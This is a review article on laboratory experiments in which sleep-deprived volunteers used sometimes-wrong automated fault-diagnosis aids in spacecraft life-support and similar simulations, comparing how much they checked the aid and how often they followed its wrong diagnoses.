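# Laboratory sleep-deprivation experiments on operators using automated decision aids

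## What sleep loss does and how reliance on an aid is measured

An automated decision aid is software that offers a diagnosis, a cue or a recommendation, which a person may accept, check or reject. Airlines, power companies and hospitals have installed such aids, usually to reduce human error, and some of their users work through the night. The aids are right most of the time. When one is wrong, the outcome depends largely on whether the user checks other information before acting.

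A small set of laboratory experiments has examined whether people short of sleep check a computer's diagnosis less than rested people do, or more. The experimenters kept volunteers awake for a night, or tested them in the early morning when the body clock makes alertness lowest, and gave them an aid that was sometimes wrong. When Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) reported one of these experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, they noted that researchers already knew something about how an aid's own properties, such as its reliability, affect the people who use it, but little about the effect of the user's state.

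Other researchers have studied sleep-deprived people who take advice from another person, and sleep-deprived operators of automated systems that give no advice. Both are relevant, but neither involves a computer's diagnosis that the participant has to accept or check.

### Time awake and the body clock

People grow sleepy for two reasons, which Van Dongen and Dinges (2005) describe in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*. The first is "homeostatic" pressure for sleep, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The second is the "circadian" rhythm of the body clock, a group of cells in the brain's hypothalamus that runs on a cycle of about 24 hours. The clock promotes wakefulness strongly in the evening and most weakly in the early morning.

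During the day, sleep pressure rises, but so does the body clock's push towards wakefulness, so a healthy person stays about equally alert. At night that push fades while sleep pressure keeps building, and alertness drops. Van Dongen and Dinges show this pattern in 13 young men who stayed awake in a laboratory for 88 hours. Every two hours the men took the Psychomotor Vigilance Task (PVT), a ten-minute reaction-time test in which any response of half a second or more counts as a lapse. Lapses increased with each day without sleep, but even after three days they still fell in the daytime and rose again at night.

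Someone who gets up at eight in the morning and takes a test at four the next morning has been awake for 20 hours and is also close to the body clock's low point, so a poor score could come from either. The first models added the two effects. Borbély (2022), in *The two-process model of sleep regulation*, recalls that in his 1982 version the tendency to sleep was the sum of a process that depends on time awake and a process that depends on the clock.

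Later experiments showed that the effects of time awake and the body clock do not simply add, because long wakefulness does much more harm at the clock's low point. Researchers can separate the two with forced desynchrony, in which volunteers live on a "day" so far from 24 hours that the body clock cannot follow it, and nearly every combination of time awake and clock time eventually occurs. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, describes one such experiment with a cycle of almost 43 hours, in which volunteers took a test of matching symbols to digits. At ten in the evening, even 25 hours awake did little harm. At six in the morning, people did fairly well after five to ten hours awake but very badly after 20 to 25.

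Comparing operators tested at 4 a.m. after a night awake with rested operators tested in the daytime measures the combined effect of sleep loss and time of day, and cannot show how much each contributed. Testing people at 5 a.m. after they have slept measures mostly the effect of time of day, though anyone who woke recently may also have some sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, which Van Dongen and Dinges describe as worse at night. The low point in performance may also come later than 5 a.m. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, alertness, sustained attention and working memory during a sleepless night reached their minimum about eight hours after the evening rise of the hormone melatonin, which works out at roughly 7:30 a.m. for participants who had not already been short of sleep.

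### Which abilities suffer most

Sleep loss impairs some abilities more than others. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, pooled 70 articles covering 1,533 healthy adults who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. They expressed each result as an effect size, Hedges's g. In its basic form, g is the sleep-deprived average minus the rested average, divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of the scores). The result is then multiplied by 1 − 3/(4df − 1) to correct for small samples, where df, the degrees of freedom, is slightly below the number of people. For a study that tests the same 20 people twice, the correction shrinks the effect size by about 4 per cent. Negative values mean worse performance after sleep loss.

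| Kind of test | Lapses or accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention (such as the PVT) | −0.762 | −0.732 |
| Working memory | −0.555 | −0.515 |
| Complex attention | −0.479 | −0.312 |
| Short-term memory, recall | −0.383 | – |
| Short-term memory, recognition | −0.378 | – |
| Processing speed | −0.245 (not significant) | −0.302 |
| Reasoning | −0.125 (not significant) | – |

If scores follow a bell curve, a value of −0.762 puts the average sleep-deprived person at about the 22nd percentile of rested people. The paper's abstract gives −0.776 for the same measure, which also corresponds to about the 22nd percentile. The value for reasoning corresponds to about the 45th percentile, and its 95% confidence interval, −0.268 to 0.016, includes zero. Lim and Dinges conclude that vigilance is the basic process that sleep loss impairs, and the one people are least able to compensate for.

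The reasoning result deserves some caution because it rests on only a dozen comparisons, which Lim and Dinges acknowledge may be too few to detect a small effect. They also excluded studies of decision-making, because those studies measured too many different things to pool. Operators using an aid have to decide whether to check its diagnosis before acting on it, usually while doing other work, so the meta-analysis only indirectly suggests how sleep loss would affect them.

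In 2015, Wickens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of complex tasks, which more closely resemble an operator's job. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* (Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, 2015) reports its two main findings. Sleep loss impaired complex thinking and multitasking considerably less than it impaired performance on simple reaction-time and vigilance tests. The losses from sleep deprivation were also about three times as large in the circadian night as in the circadian day.

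The two meta-analyses agree on simple versus complex tasks but seem to disagree on the effect of the body clock. In Lim and Dinges's data, time awake predicted the size of the loss in accuracy but not in speed, and the hour of testing predicted neither. They call this surprising. Their method was a weak way to look for a clock effect, because they pooled very different tests and estimated each person's body clock from the time of the test, assuming that everyone is at their worst at 6 a.m. The threefold figure fits the forced-desynchrony results much better and is the safer guide to what a night-time experiment should find.

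Clegg and colleagues predicted that, in work with automation, sleep loss should impair routine monitoring, before anything goes wrong, more than the harder work of diagnosing and managing a fault. The controlled attention hypothesis, which Lim and Dinges discuss, complicates this prediction. On this view, monotonous tasks suffer most because a tired person has to sustain attention without help from the task, whereas an engaging task helps to hold it. Diagnosing a fault by hand is engaging, but watching an aid correctly diagnose one fault after another is not, so a reliable aid may turn a job that sleep loss mostly spares into one that it impairs.

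### Terms for reliance

Suppose an operator is managing a spacecraft's air supply. An alarm turns from green to red, and the aid displays a diagnosis of a leaking oxygen valve and the steps for dealing with it. Clegg and colleagues used a simulation of this kind, and the example can illustrate all the terms that researchers in this field use.

*Verification* means checking the aid's output against independent information, such as the oxygen flow and tank level, before acting on it. In the simulation, an operator needs five steps to be sure of a diagnosis, so the experimenters can count how many each person takes before ordering a repair.

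If the aid diagnoses a leaking valve when the valve is sound and a sensor has failed, an operator who orders the valve repair makes a *commission error*, which is acting on an aid's output when it is wrong. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when the valve leaks but the aid displays nothing and the operator does not notice the leak.

*Complacency* is checking an automated system too little, given how fallible it is known to be. An operator who knows that the aid can err but takes only two of the five checking steps before ordering the repair is complacent, even if the valve was leaking and the repair works. *Automation bias* is using an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself, and it produces both commission and omission errors. *Misuse* is accepting an aid's wrong outputs, and *disuse* is rejecting its right ones, as when the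 aid correctly identifies the valve but the operator spends ten minutes looking for a broken sensor.

*Trust* is a person's stated belief that the aid is dependable. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire, and it is distinct from what the person does with the aid.

When the aid is right, operators order the same repair whether they check everything or nothing, so commission errors can appear only once the aid is wrong. Several experiments therefore focus on the *first automation failure*, the first wrong output of an aid that has so far been right. Each participant can experience it only once, so it gives one yes-or-no result per person, whereas researchers can count an operator's checks at every fault.

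### Why the measures can disagree

Distrusting an aid does not lead people to check it and so avoid its errors, even when they have slept. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It gave no prompt for six events and a wrong directive on six occasions. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

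Those students thought the aid worse than it was. They estimated that its directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed its wrong directives on 3.92 of the six occasions on average, about two times in three, and 23.1% of them followed all six. They also missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Students working without any aid missed 0.18 of the same six. (The aid was still worth having. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it.)

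Low trust in the aid is compatible with following it. For someone who is not going to check the gauges, following an aid that is right four times in five is reasonable. Low trust should have prompted operators to check, but checking took effort away from a joystick task that demanded nearly constant attention. Trust is a belief about the aid, and checking depends both on that belief and on how much work a person is willing to do. A night without sleep could well change that willingness without changing trust, in which case the effect would show up clearly in the number of checks but not in a trust questionnaire.

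Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both people who follow the aid without looking at the other readings and people who follow it after seeing that those readings contradict it. More checking therefore protects operators only if they take in what the readings show and give it proper weight. Researchers can separate these cases and tell whether checking helped only if they record both checks and errors.

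### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that tired people check the aid less because accepting its answer saves effort. The attention needed to monitor the aid is also what sleep loss damages most. In the oxygen valve example, an operator at five in the morning would look at fewer readings than a rested one, order the repair sooner, and make more commission errors when the diagnosis was wrong.

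The opposite prediction is that tired people protect themselves by checking more. They know they are tired, and they guard against their own lapses. Clegg and colleagues suggest a further motive: passively watching an automatic system is taxing, and actively inspecting it may be a way of making the job bearable. On this account the operator looks at more readings than a rested one before touching the valve, and probably pays for it in time or in the secondary tasks, the lesser duties beside the one that matters most. (The psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model treats the matter as a choice about where to spend limited effort.)

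General research on sleep loss does not settle which is right. Lim and Dinges found that, averaged over all their tests, sleep deprivation did not shift people towards either faster or more careful answers. They cite older work in which sleep-deprived people doing complex tasks at their own pace slowed down but kept their accuracy. Checking a diagnosis is often such a task, which is a slight reason to expect more checking, but only when the operator has time.

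## Sleep-deprived operators of automated systems that gave no advice

Several teams have put sleep-deprived people in charge of automated systems that ran a process but did not diagnose faults. When something broke, the operators had to find the cause themselves. These experiments show how tired people ration their effort when they have several tasks at once, and whether they keep checking their instruments.

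### The compensatory control model

Much of this work tests Hockey's compensatory control model. In the model, a person works towards a goal, such as keeping the oxygen in a spacecraft cabin within a safe range. While things go well, the person compares the result with the goal and makes small corrections, which take little effort. When the task gets harder, or the person has missed a night's sleep, these corrections are no longer enough. The person notices performance slipping and either spends more effort to keep the goal where it is, or holds effort steady and lowers a goal, for instance by accepting slower responses or letting a less important task slide.

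An operator who gives priority to the main task may do it as well when tired as when rested, so an experiment that measures only that task could miss the harm from sleep loss. According to the model, the operator feels strained because the extra effort is unpleasant, and does worse on secondary tasks as effort shifts away from them. The operator may also switch to ways of doing the main task that need less planning or memory, such as waiting for an alarm instead of watching the gauges for early signs of trouble.

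For work with decision aids, the most worrying of these effects of sleep loss is the shift to relying on alarms, which takes less effort, because it can go unnoticed for a long time. An operator who waits for alarms does about as well as one who watches the gauges, until an alarm fails or comes too late.

The model is easy to fit to results after the fact, because if performance on the primary task holds up and almost anything else changes, a supporter can call the change a side effect of compensation. Clear evidence against it would be worse performance on the primary task but not on the secondary tasks, or no decline on any task and no extra effort.

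### Spacecraft life support after a night awake

Hockey, Wastell and Sauer (1998) tested the model in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and User Interface on Complex Performance*. Sixteen people operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system through two interfaces, after normal sleep and after one night without sleep. Sleep loss did not impair performance on the primary task. It changed operators' strategies and worsened their performance on secondary tasks only with the interface on which the computer scheduled access to information.

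Sauer's doctoral thesis, *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (1997), which Hockey and Wastell supervised, includes an experiment that matches this one in size, task and conditions. The two are almost certainly the same experiment, and the thesis gives much more detail.

The operators' primary task was to keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within range. Automatic controllers did this until something failed, and then operators took over by hand. Operators also had to acknowledge alarms, log each fault they identified, and record the oxygen tank's level every four minutes without a reminder. The system worked normally for half of each session, and in the other half the oxygen controller failed, the cabin leaked, or a blocked mixer reduced the air supply.

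The participants were 14 men and two women, mostly postgraduates in science and engineering, with an average age of 25 and about six hours' training. Each worked four two-hour sessions, one for each combination of sleep condition and interface, in an order that differed between groups. With the "operator-centred" interface, they could look at any reading and use any control at any time. The "machine-centred" interface hid the cabin levels and locked the controls until an alarm appeared.

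For the sleepless sessions, the experimenters kept participants in the laboratory from ten in the evening, with films, games and jigsaws, and began the session at nine the next morning. Someone who had got up at eight the previous day would have been awake for 25 hours when the session began. But by mid-morning the body clock is again increasingly promoting wakefulness, so the experiment probably missed the hours when participants were most impaired.

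The cabin readings were out of range 13.2% of the time after participants had spent a night awake and 12.5% of the time after they had slept normally, a difference well within chance. Maintaining this performance took more effort after the night awake. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated their fatigue 25 to 29 points higher and their mental effort about 10 points higher.

| Measure | Open access, rested | Open access, no sleep | Restricted access, rested | Restricted access, no sleep |
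|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults correctly identified (%) | 71.8 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| Tank readings taken on time (%) | 39.6 | 33.3 | 29.9 | 28.7 |
| Fatigue (0–100) | 36.4 | 61.6 | 31.1 | 59.9 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 42.6 | 52.8 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

In the secondary tasks, sleep loss had no reliable effect on the tank readings. It slowed responses to alarms, but only under restricted access, where tired participants took about twice as long as in any other condition. This fits the 1998 paper, but the measure is flawed. Some participants admitted in interviews that they had deliberately left alarms unanswered under restricted access, because an active alarm unlocked the displays and controls.

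The fault log, however, showed that sleep loss lowered participants' diagnostic accuracy by 13 percentage points when they had open access, but not when access was restricted. Sauer suggests that open access helps only an alert operator, because a tired one has too few mental resources left to use the extra information.

After a night awake, participants also checked the cabin readings less often and intervened more, making 0.38 control actions a minute compared with 0.34 after normal sleep. The increase came entirely from switching components on and off, which takes less foresight than choosing a new setting and predicting its effect. Sauer interprets the drop in monitoring as a riskier strategy in which operators relied more on alarms. This may have led to the extra interventions, since an operator who checks less often finds problems later, when they need more correction.

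In the thesis, sleep loss reduced monitoring when the results for both interfaces were combined, and its effect on interventions was not reliably larger with restricted access. In the 1998 paper, strategy changed only with restricted access. This difference matters for decision aids. If tired people look less only when software makes looking difficult, there is little reason to expect them to neglect evidence that is one click away, but there is more reason to expect it if they look less whatever the interface.

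The thesis offers too little evidence to support the more worrying interpretation. The drop in monitoring was barely statistically significant (F(1,15) = 4.79, p ≈ 0.045), and monitoring was one of ten measures, which makes a chance result more likely. Sauer found that the results agreed with the model's general predictions but contradicted several of its more specific ones. He had expected sleep loss to impair performance on the secondary tasks. Instead, participants seemed to try to keep up with every task, which took more effort and left them checking the readings less often.

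### Night work and emergency procedures

*Performance in a Complex Multiple-Task Environment during a Laboratory-Based Simulation* (Sauer, Wastell and colleagues, 2003) simulated occasional night work instead of enforcing wakefulness. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 1998 experiment. Performance on the primary task did not change, but performance on a secondary task fell, as the model predicts. The same pattern thus appeared in conditions closer to an ordinary night shift.

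Sauer later reviewed several studies that used a similar simulation, the Cabin Air Management System, to see how crews adapt to stress. *Simulated Spaceflight Operations Under Sleep Deprivation and Confinement* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports that none of those studies found a drop in performance on the primary task, though some found drops on particular secondary tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment looks like an exception. Eight male students stayed awake for three nights in an isolation room, while 12 others lived normally. Each group was meant to have 12 people, but a technical failure destroyed four people's data. Both groups worked through 11 emergency procedures from a Chinese spacecraft handbook, against a countdown. The isolated group was slower overall. On procedures that involved operating simulated buttons, its average time rose 31%, from 10.67 after nine hours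 awake to 13.94 after 33 hours.

Sleep loss may explain only part of the difference between the groups. The first test came after nine hours awake, as on an ordinary day, and the gap did not reliably widen over the next two days. Confinement could have slowed the isolated students from the start. But the tests took place at about five in the afternoon, when the body clock supports alertness, so the experiment could easily have understated the effect of sleep loss at night.

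The students were also timed and followed an on-screen flowchart that set out each step, so they had no secondary task to neglect and little room to switch to a less effortful strategy. According to Hockey's model, any decline in performance on the main task should be hardest to mask under these conditions. The flowchart told the students what to do but did not offer a diagnosis that might be wrong, so these results also provide no direct evidence about reliance on advice.

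### Ships, uninhabited aircraft and satellites

Sleep-deprived ship navigators slowed down to stay accurate. Gould, Hirvonen and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of 60 hours of total sleep deprivation on two methods*, had five navigators sail ten routes in realistic simulators over two separate weeks while staying awake for up to 60 hours, using either paper charts or an electronic chart system. They navigated better with the electronic system, and sleep loss had little effect on how well they navigated with either method. But sleepy navigators slowed down more with the electronic charts. Their performance on secondary tasks declined equally with both methods.

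Brain recordings also showed more microsleeps (brief, involuntary lapses into sleep) with the electronic charts, even though these gave better results. Gould and colleagues suggest that electronic navigation may have left people less aroused. That is hard to reconcile with the navigators' own ratings and heart-rate data, which both indicated a higher workload with the electronic system. Five people are far too few to show that microsleeps would increase on most ships, but the finding is a reason not to judge a tired operator's alertness by the quality of the result.

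In a study for the US Air Force, Wilson, Russell and Caldwell (*Performance and Psychophysiological Measures of Fatigue Effects on Aviation Related Tasks*, 2006) tested nine young adults five times between 9 p.m. and late the next morning, when the participants had been awake for 28 or 29 hours. In one task, the participants supervised four uninhabited aircraft that flew themselves on a simulated bombing mission. They had to find targets on radar images, give each aircraft its release command in time, and deal with faults such as a failed fuel pump.

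The results were erratic. The number of releases completed in time fell during the night for easy images but not for difficult ones. Even for the easy images, performance recovered at about four in the morning before dropping again. With difficult images, participants marked the most false targets in the first and last sessions. They responded most slowly to aircraft faults in the last session, as one would expect. Wilson and colleagues concede that neither fatigue nor the body clock straightforwardly explains all of these results.

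The same study also used a four-part flight simulation, which gave a clearer pattern. Tired participants responded more slowly to warning lights and were worse at a continuous tracking task. They did not get reliably worse at managing fuel or handling radio requests, which take more thought. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the simpler tasks were less engaging, which fits the controlled attention hypothesis.

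Operators who cope with tiredness by waiting for alarms save effort, but they rely on noticing and answering a signal promptly, which was one of the things these participants did worse. In the life-support experiment, too, tired participants were slowest to acknowledge alarms when the interface showed them little other information.

The satellite experiment is the weakest evidence of the group. In *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays* (Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues, 2018), eight people steered two small satellites across a laboratory floor while avoiding simulated space debris. They spent only 3.5 to 4.5 hours in bed on each of the three nights before one session, and nine hours in bed each night before the other.

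Sleep had no significant overall effect on how long the satellites survived, but the order of the sessions mattered. In the second session, sleep-deprived participants kept the satellites going for an average of 55.9 seconds, compared with 42.7 for rested participants. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to learning, because the sleep-deprived group had been rested in the first session, when everyone was new to the task. That is plausible, but with eight participants the difference could also reflect who happened to be in each group. The task was so hard that only 6.5% of trials ended without a collision.

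One of the two displays in this study was close to a decision aid. It showed where the satellites would be three, six and nine seconds later, and it circled a satellite in red when it came too near an obstacle. People who had been rested in their first session judged the satellites' direction of motion better with this display, but people who had been short of sleep did not. The finding is about whether people could use good information, and the experiment did not test whether a tired operator would question a false warning.

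### Why researchers could expect more reliance on an aid

These experiments make it reasonable to predict that tired operators would rely more on an automated aid. They mostly protected the task that mattered most and saved effort where they could. In the life-support simulation they looked at the readings less, and those with open access identified fewer faults. An aid that diagnoses faults would relieve them of work they had become worse at. Since the aid is usually right, they could save further effort by accepting its diagnosis without checking and still keep the cabin safe nearly every time.

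The experiments cannot show whether sleep-deprived operators follow wrong advice, because the operators could neglect the readings but had no diagnosis to accept or reject. Monitoring a system for faults is also a different task from checking a specific diagnosis after an alarm. Monitoring is vulnerable to sleep loss because it is monotonous and open-ended, whereas checking a diagnosis is short and has a clear purpose, and the alarm may rouse the operator.

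Hockey's model also leaves open whether tired operators would check an automated aid less often. They should drop checking if they see it as optional, but protect it and let something else go if they see it as part of the main goal of getting the diagnosis right. The aid could even make checking easier to keep up, since it takes over some of the diagnostic work and leaves operators with effort to spare. How they treat checking may depend on their training and on what they have heard about the aid's mistakes. To find out, experimenters had to give tired operators an aid that was sometimes wrong and count how often they checked it, as Reichenbach and colleagues later did.

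## The Berlin experiment: fault diagnosis with an automated aid after a night awake

In Berlin, the psychologists Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave sleep-deprived operators an automated diagnosis to accept or reject, which the earlier life-support experiments had lacked. After more than 20 hours awake, participants checked the aid's diagnoses slightly more than they did when rested, although the psychologists had expected them to save effort by checking less. Only one of the 16 participants who received a wrong diagnosis at night followed it, compared with seven of the 16 who received it by day.

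The team had presented an earlier version at a conference in 2009. Clegg and colleagues cite that version for the same finding, that tired operators tended to compensate by looking at more information, but it is not independent confirmation.

### From alarm to repair

The participants worked with AutoCAMS 2.0, a later version of the spacecraft life-support simulation that Hockey, Wastell and Sauer had used. It has five subsystems (oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity) and a decision aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent).

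When an oxygen valve starts to leak, for example, a master alarm comes on, a clock begins counting the seconds since the fault, and AFIRA displays a diagnosis. The operator can check the diagnosis against the tank levels, the flow through the valves and a graph of each subsystem's recent history. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for only ten seconds. The computer's log therefore shows which readings each person called up before acting.

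A complete check takes only a few clicks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two daytime experiments with the same simulation and describes the checks for each kind of fault. Simple faults need two readings, and harder ones need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two control actions, because two different faults look alike until the operator changes something and watches what happens.

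If the readings agree with the diagnosis, the operator chooses the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the oxygen by hand. If the repair is correct, the alarm turns green and the system runs automatically again. Otherwise the alarm stays red, and the operator has to keep controlling the oxygen while looking for the real cause.

As secondary tasks, operators record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click as fast as they can on a "communication link" icon that appears at random about twice a minute.

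Reichenbach and colleagues compared two versions of AFIRA. The diagnosis-only aid named the fault and left the rest to the operator. The full-repair aid also controlled the oxygen and carried out the repair once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis took the same steps with either aid, but accepting the diagnosis saved much more work with the full-repair aid.

### Two sessions and one wrong diagnosis

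The participants were 32 engineering students aged 19 to 32. The experimenters excluded extreme evening types, whose body clocks run late. Each student spent four hours learning to diagnose eight faults by hand and passed a 45-minute test on another day. Half the students then used each version of the aid.

Every student worked a day session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and a night session from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart. Half had the day session first. The experimenters told them to get up at 8 a.m. before each session and used a motion sensor to check that they did. The students had therefore been awake for two hours when the day session began and for 20 hours when the night session began.

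Each session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. The students diagnosed faults by hand in the first and last blocks and had the aid, AFIRA, in the three blocks between. All 18 of the aid's diagnoses in the first session were correct, and so were the first 18 in the second. At the end of the fourth block of the second session, a seventh fault occurred and AFIRA misdiagnosed it. In the night session this happened at about seven in the morning, when the students had been awake for about 23 hours.

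The experimenters had good reason to save the failure for the end, because seeing an aid fail changes how people use it. In the second of Manzey and colleagues' daytime experiments, the aid gave some students a wrong diagnosis at the start. Over the next 20 faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, those students viewed 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen the aid fail. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and then slowly recovered, but their checking stayed high. A failure in the first session of the sleep experiment would probably have affected everything the students did in the second.

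When the experimenters introduced the aid, they told the students that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

### Checking and errors

The students took longer to act on the aid's diagnoses at night, and viewed more of the readings they needed.

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
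| Needed readings viewed before that order | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The first two rows compare the same 32 students in both sessions, and the last row compares two different groups of 16. The full-repair aid made no reliable difference to any of the three measures, even though students using it had more to gain from accepting a diagnosis quickly.

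The difference in checking between day and night was small in absolute terms. Assuming an average of three readings per fault, checking all 18 correct diagnoses in a session would take 54 readings, of which students skipped about four by day and one or two at night. That is a difference of two or three readings in two hours of work with the aid. But it was about as large as the difference between students who had seen the aid fail and those who had not.

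The gap in errors was much larger, and the difficulty of spotting the wrong diagnosis does not explain it. In Manzey and colleagues' first daytime experiment, the aid failed at the same point in a similar series of blocks. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly, while 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis.

The daytime experiments also show how much the error rate varies among rested people. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported the second of those experiments, so the two papers share one set of results. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported an earlier experiment that produced far more errors. The table excludes students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis, and its counts of correct diagnoses exclude those from practice.

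| Experiment and condition | Correct diagnoses beforehand | Followed the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep experiment, night | 36 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Sleep experiment, day | 36 | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| 2012 paper, first experiment, day | 18 | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| 2012 paper, second experiment, short run, day | 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| 2012 paper, second experiment, long run, day | 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| 2008 experiment, day | 11 | 17 of 23 (74%) |

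The daytime rate in the sleep experiment is typical of rested students. The night rate is the lowest, but by a narrow margin. One more error would have made it 2 of 16, or 12.5%, about the same as for rested students in the long run of the second experiment. The 2008 figure is the least comparable, because AFIRA's alarm had already missed some faults before the wrong diagnosis appeared.

These comparisons suggest that sleep loss did not increase commission errors in this task. The evidence that it reduced them is weaker, because the rate among rested students ranges from 14% to 74% and nobody has fully explained the variation.

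### What the students who erred had looked at

Reichenbach and colleagues compared the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day with the nine who rejected it. The seven had viewed 75.5% of the readings they needed, on average, and the nine had viewed 94.9%. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on, while the nine had stayed careful. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, the seven viewed an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed, and every one of the nine viewed all of them. (With only one error at night, the researchers could not make the same comparison there.)

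This suggests that people follow wrong advice partly because they have stopped looking. But in the first daytime experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had viewed every reading needed to show it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if something had made them stop and think, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed.

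In their second daytime experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, including two who had already seen the aid fail once. Six of the 11 had not looked at all the readings. Of the five who had, four could not report them correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

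Someone who has been awake for 23 hours might click through every reading from habit and take in none of them, a danger Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". But 15 of the 16 students who got the wrong diagnosis from the aid at night rejected it, so nearly all of them must have understood at least some of what they saw. The extra time they spent on each diagnosis may have helped as much as the extra readings did.

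### What the extra checking cost

The students' repair orders were as accurate overall at night, when they were tired, as during the day. Their first order was correct for 91.9% of faults in the opening manual block, 96.1% in the closing manual block, and more than 98% when they had the aid.

However, they controlled the oxygen less well at night, when it was out of range for longer (F(1,30) = 8.55, p < .01). Sauer's participants had shown almost no such decline, perhaps because their sessions began at nine in the morning.

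The students also responded more slowly to the communication link at night. By day the aid freed some of their attention, and they responded in 1,907 milliseconds on average with it and 2,006 without it. At night their responses slowed over the session even with the aid. The experimenters counted only responses during faults, when the students were also checking the diagnosis, so the extra checking could partly explain the slowing. The students did the other secondary task, recording carbon dioxide levels, about as punctually at night as by day.

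The students rated both their workload and their effort higher at night. Their effort ratings also rose sharply after the fourth block. Reichenbach and colleagues point out that the aid failed then, but it failed only in the second session. The return to manual work could explain the rise just as well, because in both sessions the students had to diagnose faults without the aid in the fifth block.

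### When the aid was withdrawn

While students had the full-repair aid, it protected them from the effects of a night awake better than the diagnosis-only aid did. Its users identified faults as fast at night as by day. Users of the diagnosis-only aid were slower at night in their first block with it, and then caught up.

The advantage reversed in the last block, when students worked without an aid. Those who had used the full-repair aid had considerably more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day, whereas those who had used the diagnosis-only aid did not. Tiredness alone cannot explain this, because both groups had been awake equally long. The evidence is weak, however. With 16 students using each aid, the statistical test for this pattern only just reached significance for fault identification time (p = .05) and fell short of it for oxygen control (p < .09).

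Rested students showed a milder version of the problem. In the first daytime experiment, students whose aid left the oxygen control to them got better at it between the first manual block and the last, while students with the full-repair aid got slightly worse. Lack of practice is a natural explanation, since the aid had been controlling the oxygen for two hours. They did not get slower at diagnosing faults by hand.

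At night, however, diagnosis also slowed. Lack of practice explains that less easily, because both aids had named the faults for their users and so neither group had practised diagnosis more than the other. Perhaps people who had been doing less faced a larger jump in work, and a tired person copes worse with a sudden jump. If the effect is real, losing the aid that helps most during a night shift also does the most harm, and an operator who has just caught the aid in a mistake may well stop using it.

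### Were the tired students careful or just slow?

Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that sleepy operators interact with an aid more carefully. Part of their evidence is that operators took longer to issue a repair order, but this doesn't establish the conclusion on its own. They measure "verification time" from the alarm to the first repair order, and "fault identification time" from the alarm to the correct repair order. With the aid, more than 98% of first orders were correct, so the two measures are nearly the same. The same delay at night therefore counts as more careful checking on the first measure and as worse performance on the second.

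The extra readings explain only part of the delay. Students took 3.1 seconds longer at night, an increase of 16%, but the share of needed readings they viewed rose by only about 5%. At their daytime pace, the additional readings would have taken about one second. They may have spent the other two seconds being more careful, by studying each reading for longer or opening readings they did not strictly need. They may also have been slower to notice the alarm, find the right place on the screen or understand what they saw. Slower reflexes contributed very little, since average reaction time on the PVT was only 16 milliseconds longer at night.

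The fuller sampling is better evidence of greater care than the slowness is. A student who was slower but no more careful would have taken longer over the same readings. Slowness alone doesn't explain why the students viewed more of the readings they needed, or why almost all of those who met the wrong diagnosis at night caught it.

The sampling measure is also limited, because rested students already viewed 92% of the needed readings. It could show a large drop in checking at night but only a small increase. It was still a fair test of the prediction that tired people stop checking, and the prediction failed.

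### The order of the sessions

The wrong diagnosis always came in the second session, so the two groups differed in more than their alertness when they received it. The students who received it at night had first used the aid a week earlier, when they were rested. Those who received it by day had first used the aid after a night awake, and had been introduced to it and warned to check it in the middle of that night. If they took in the warning poorly or had forgotten it a week later, they might have checked less in the day session for a reason unrelated to being rested.

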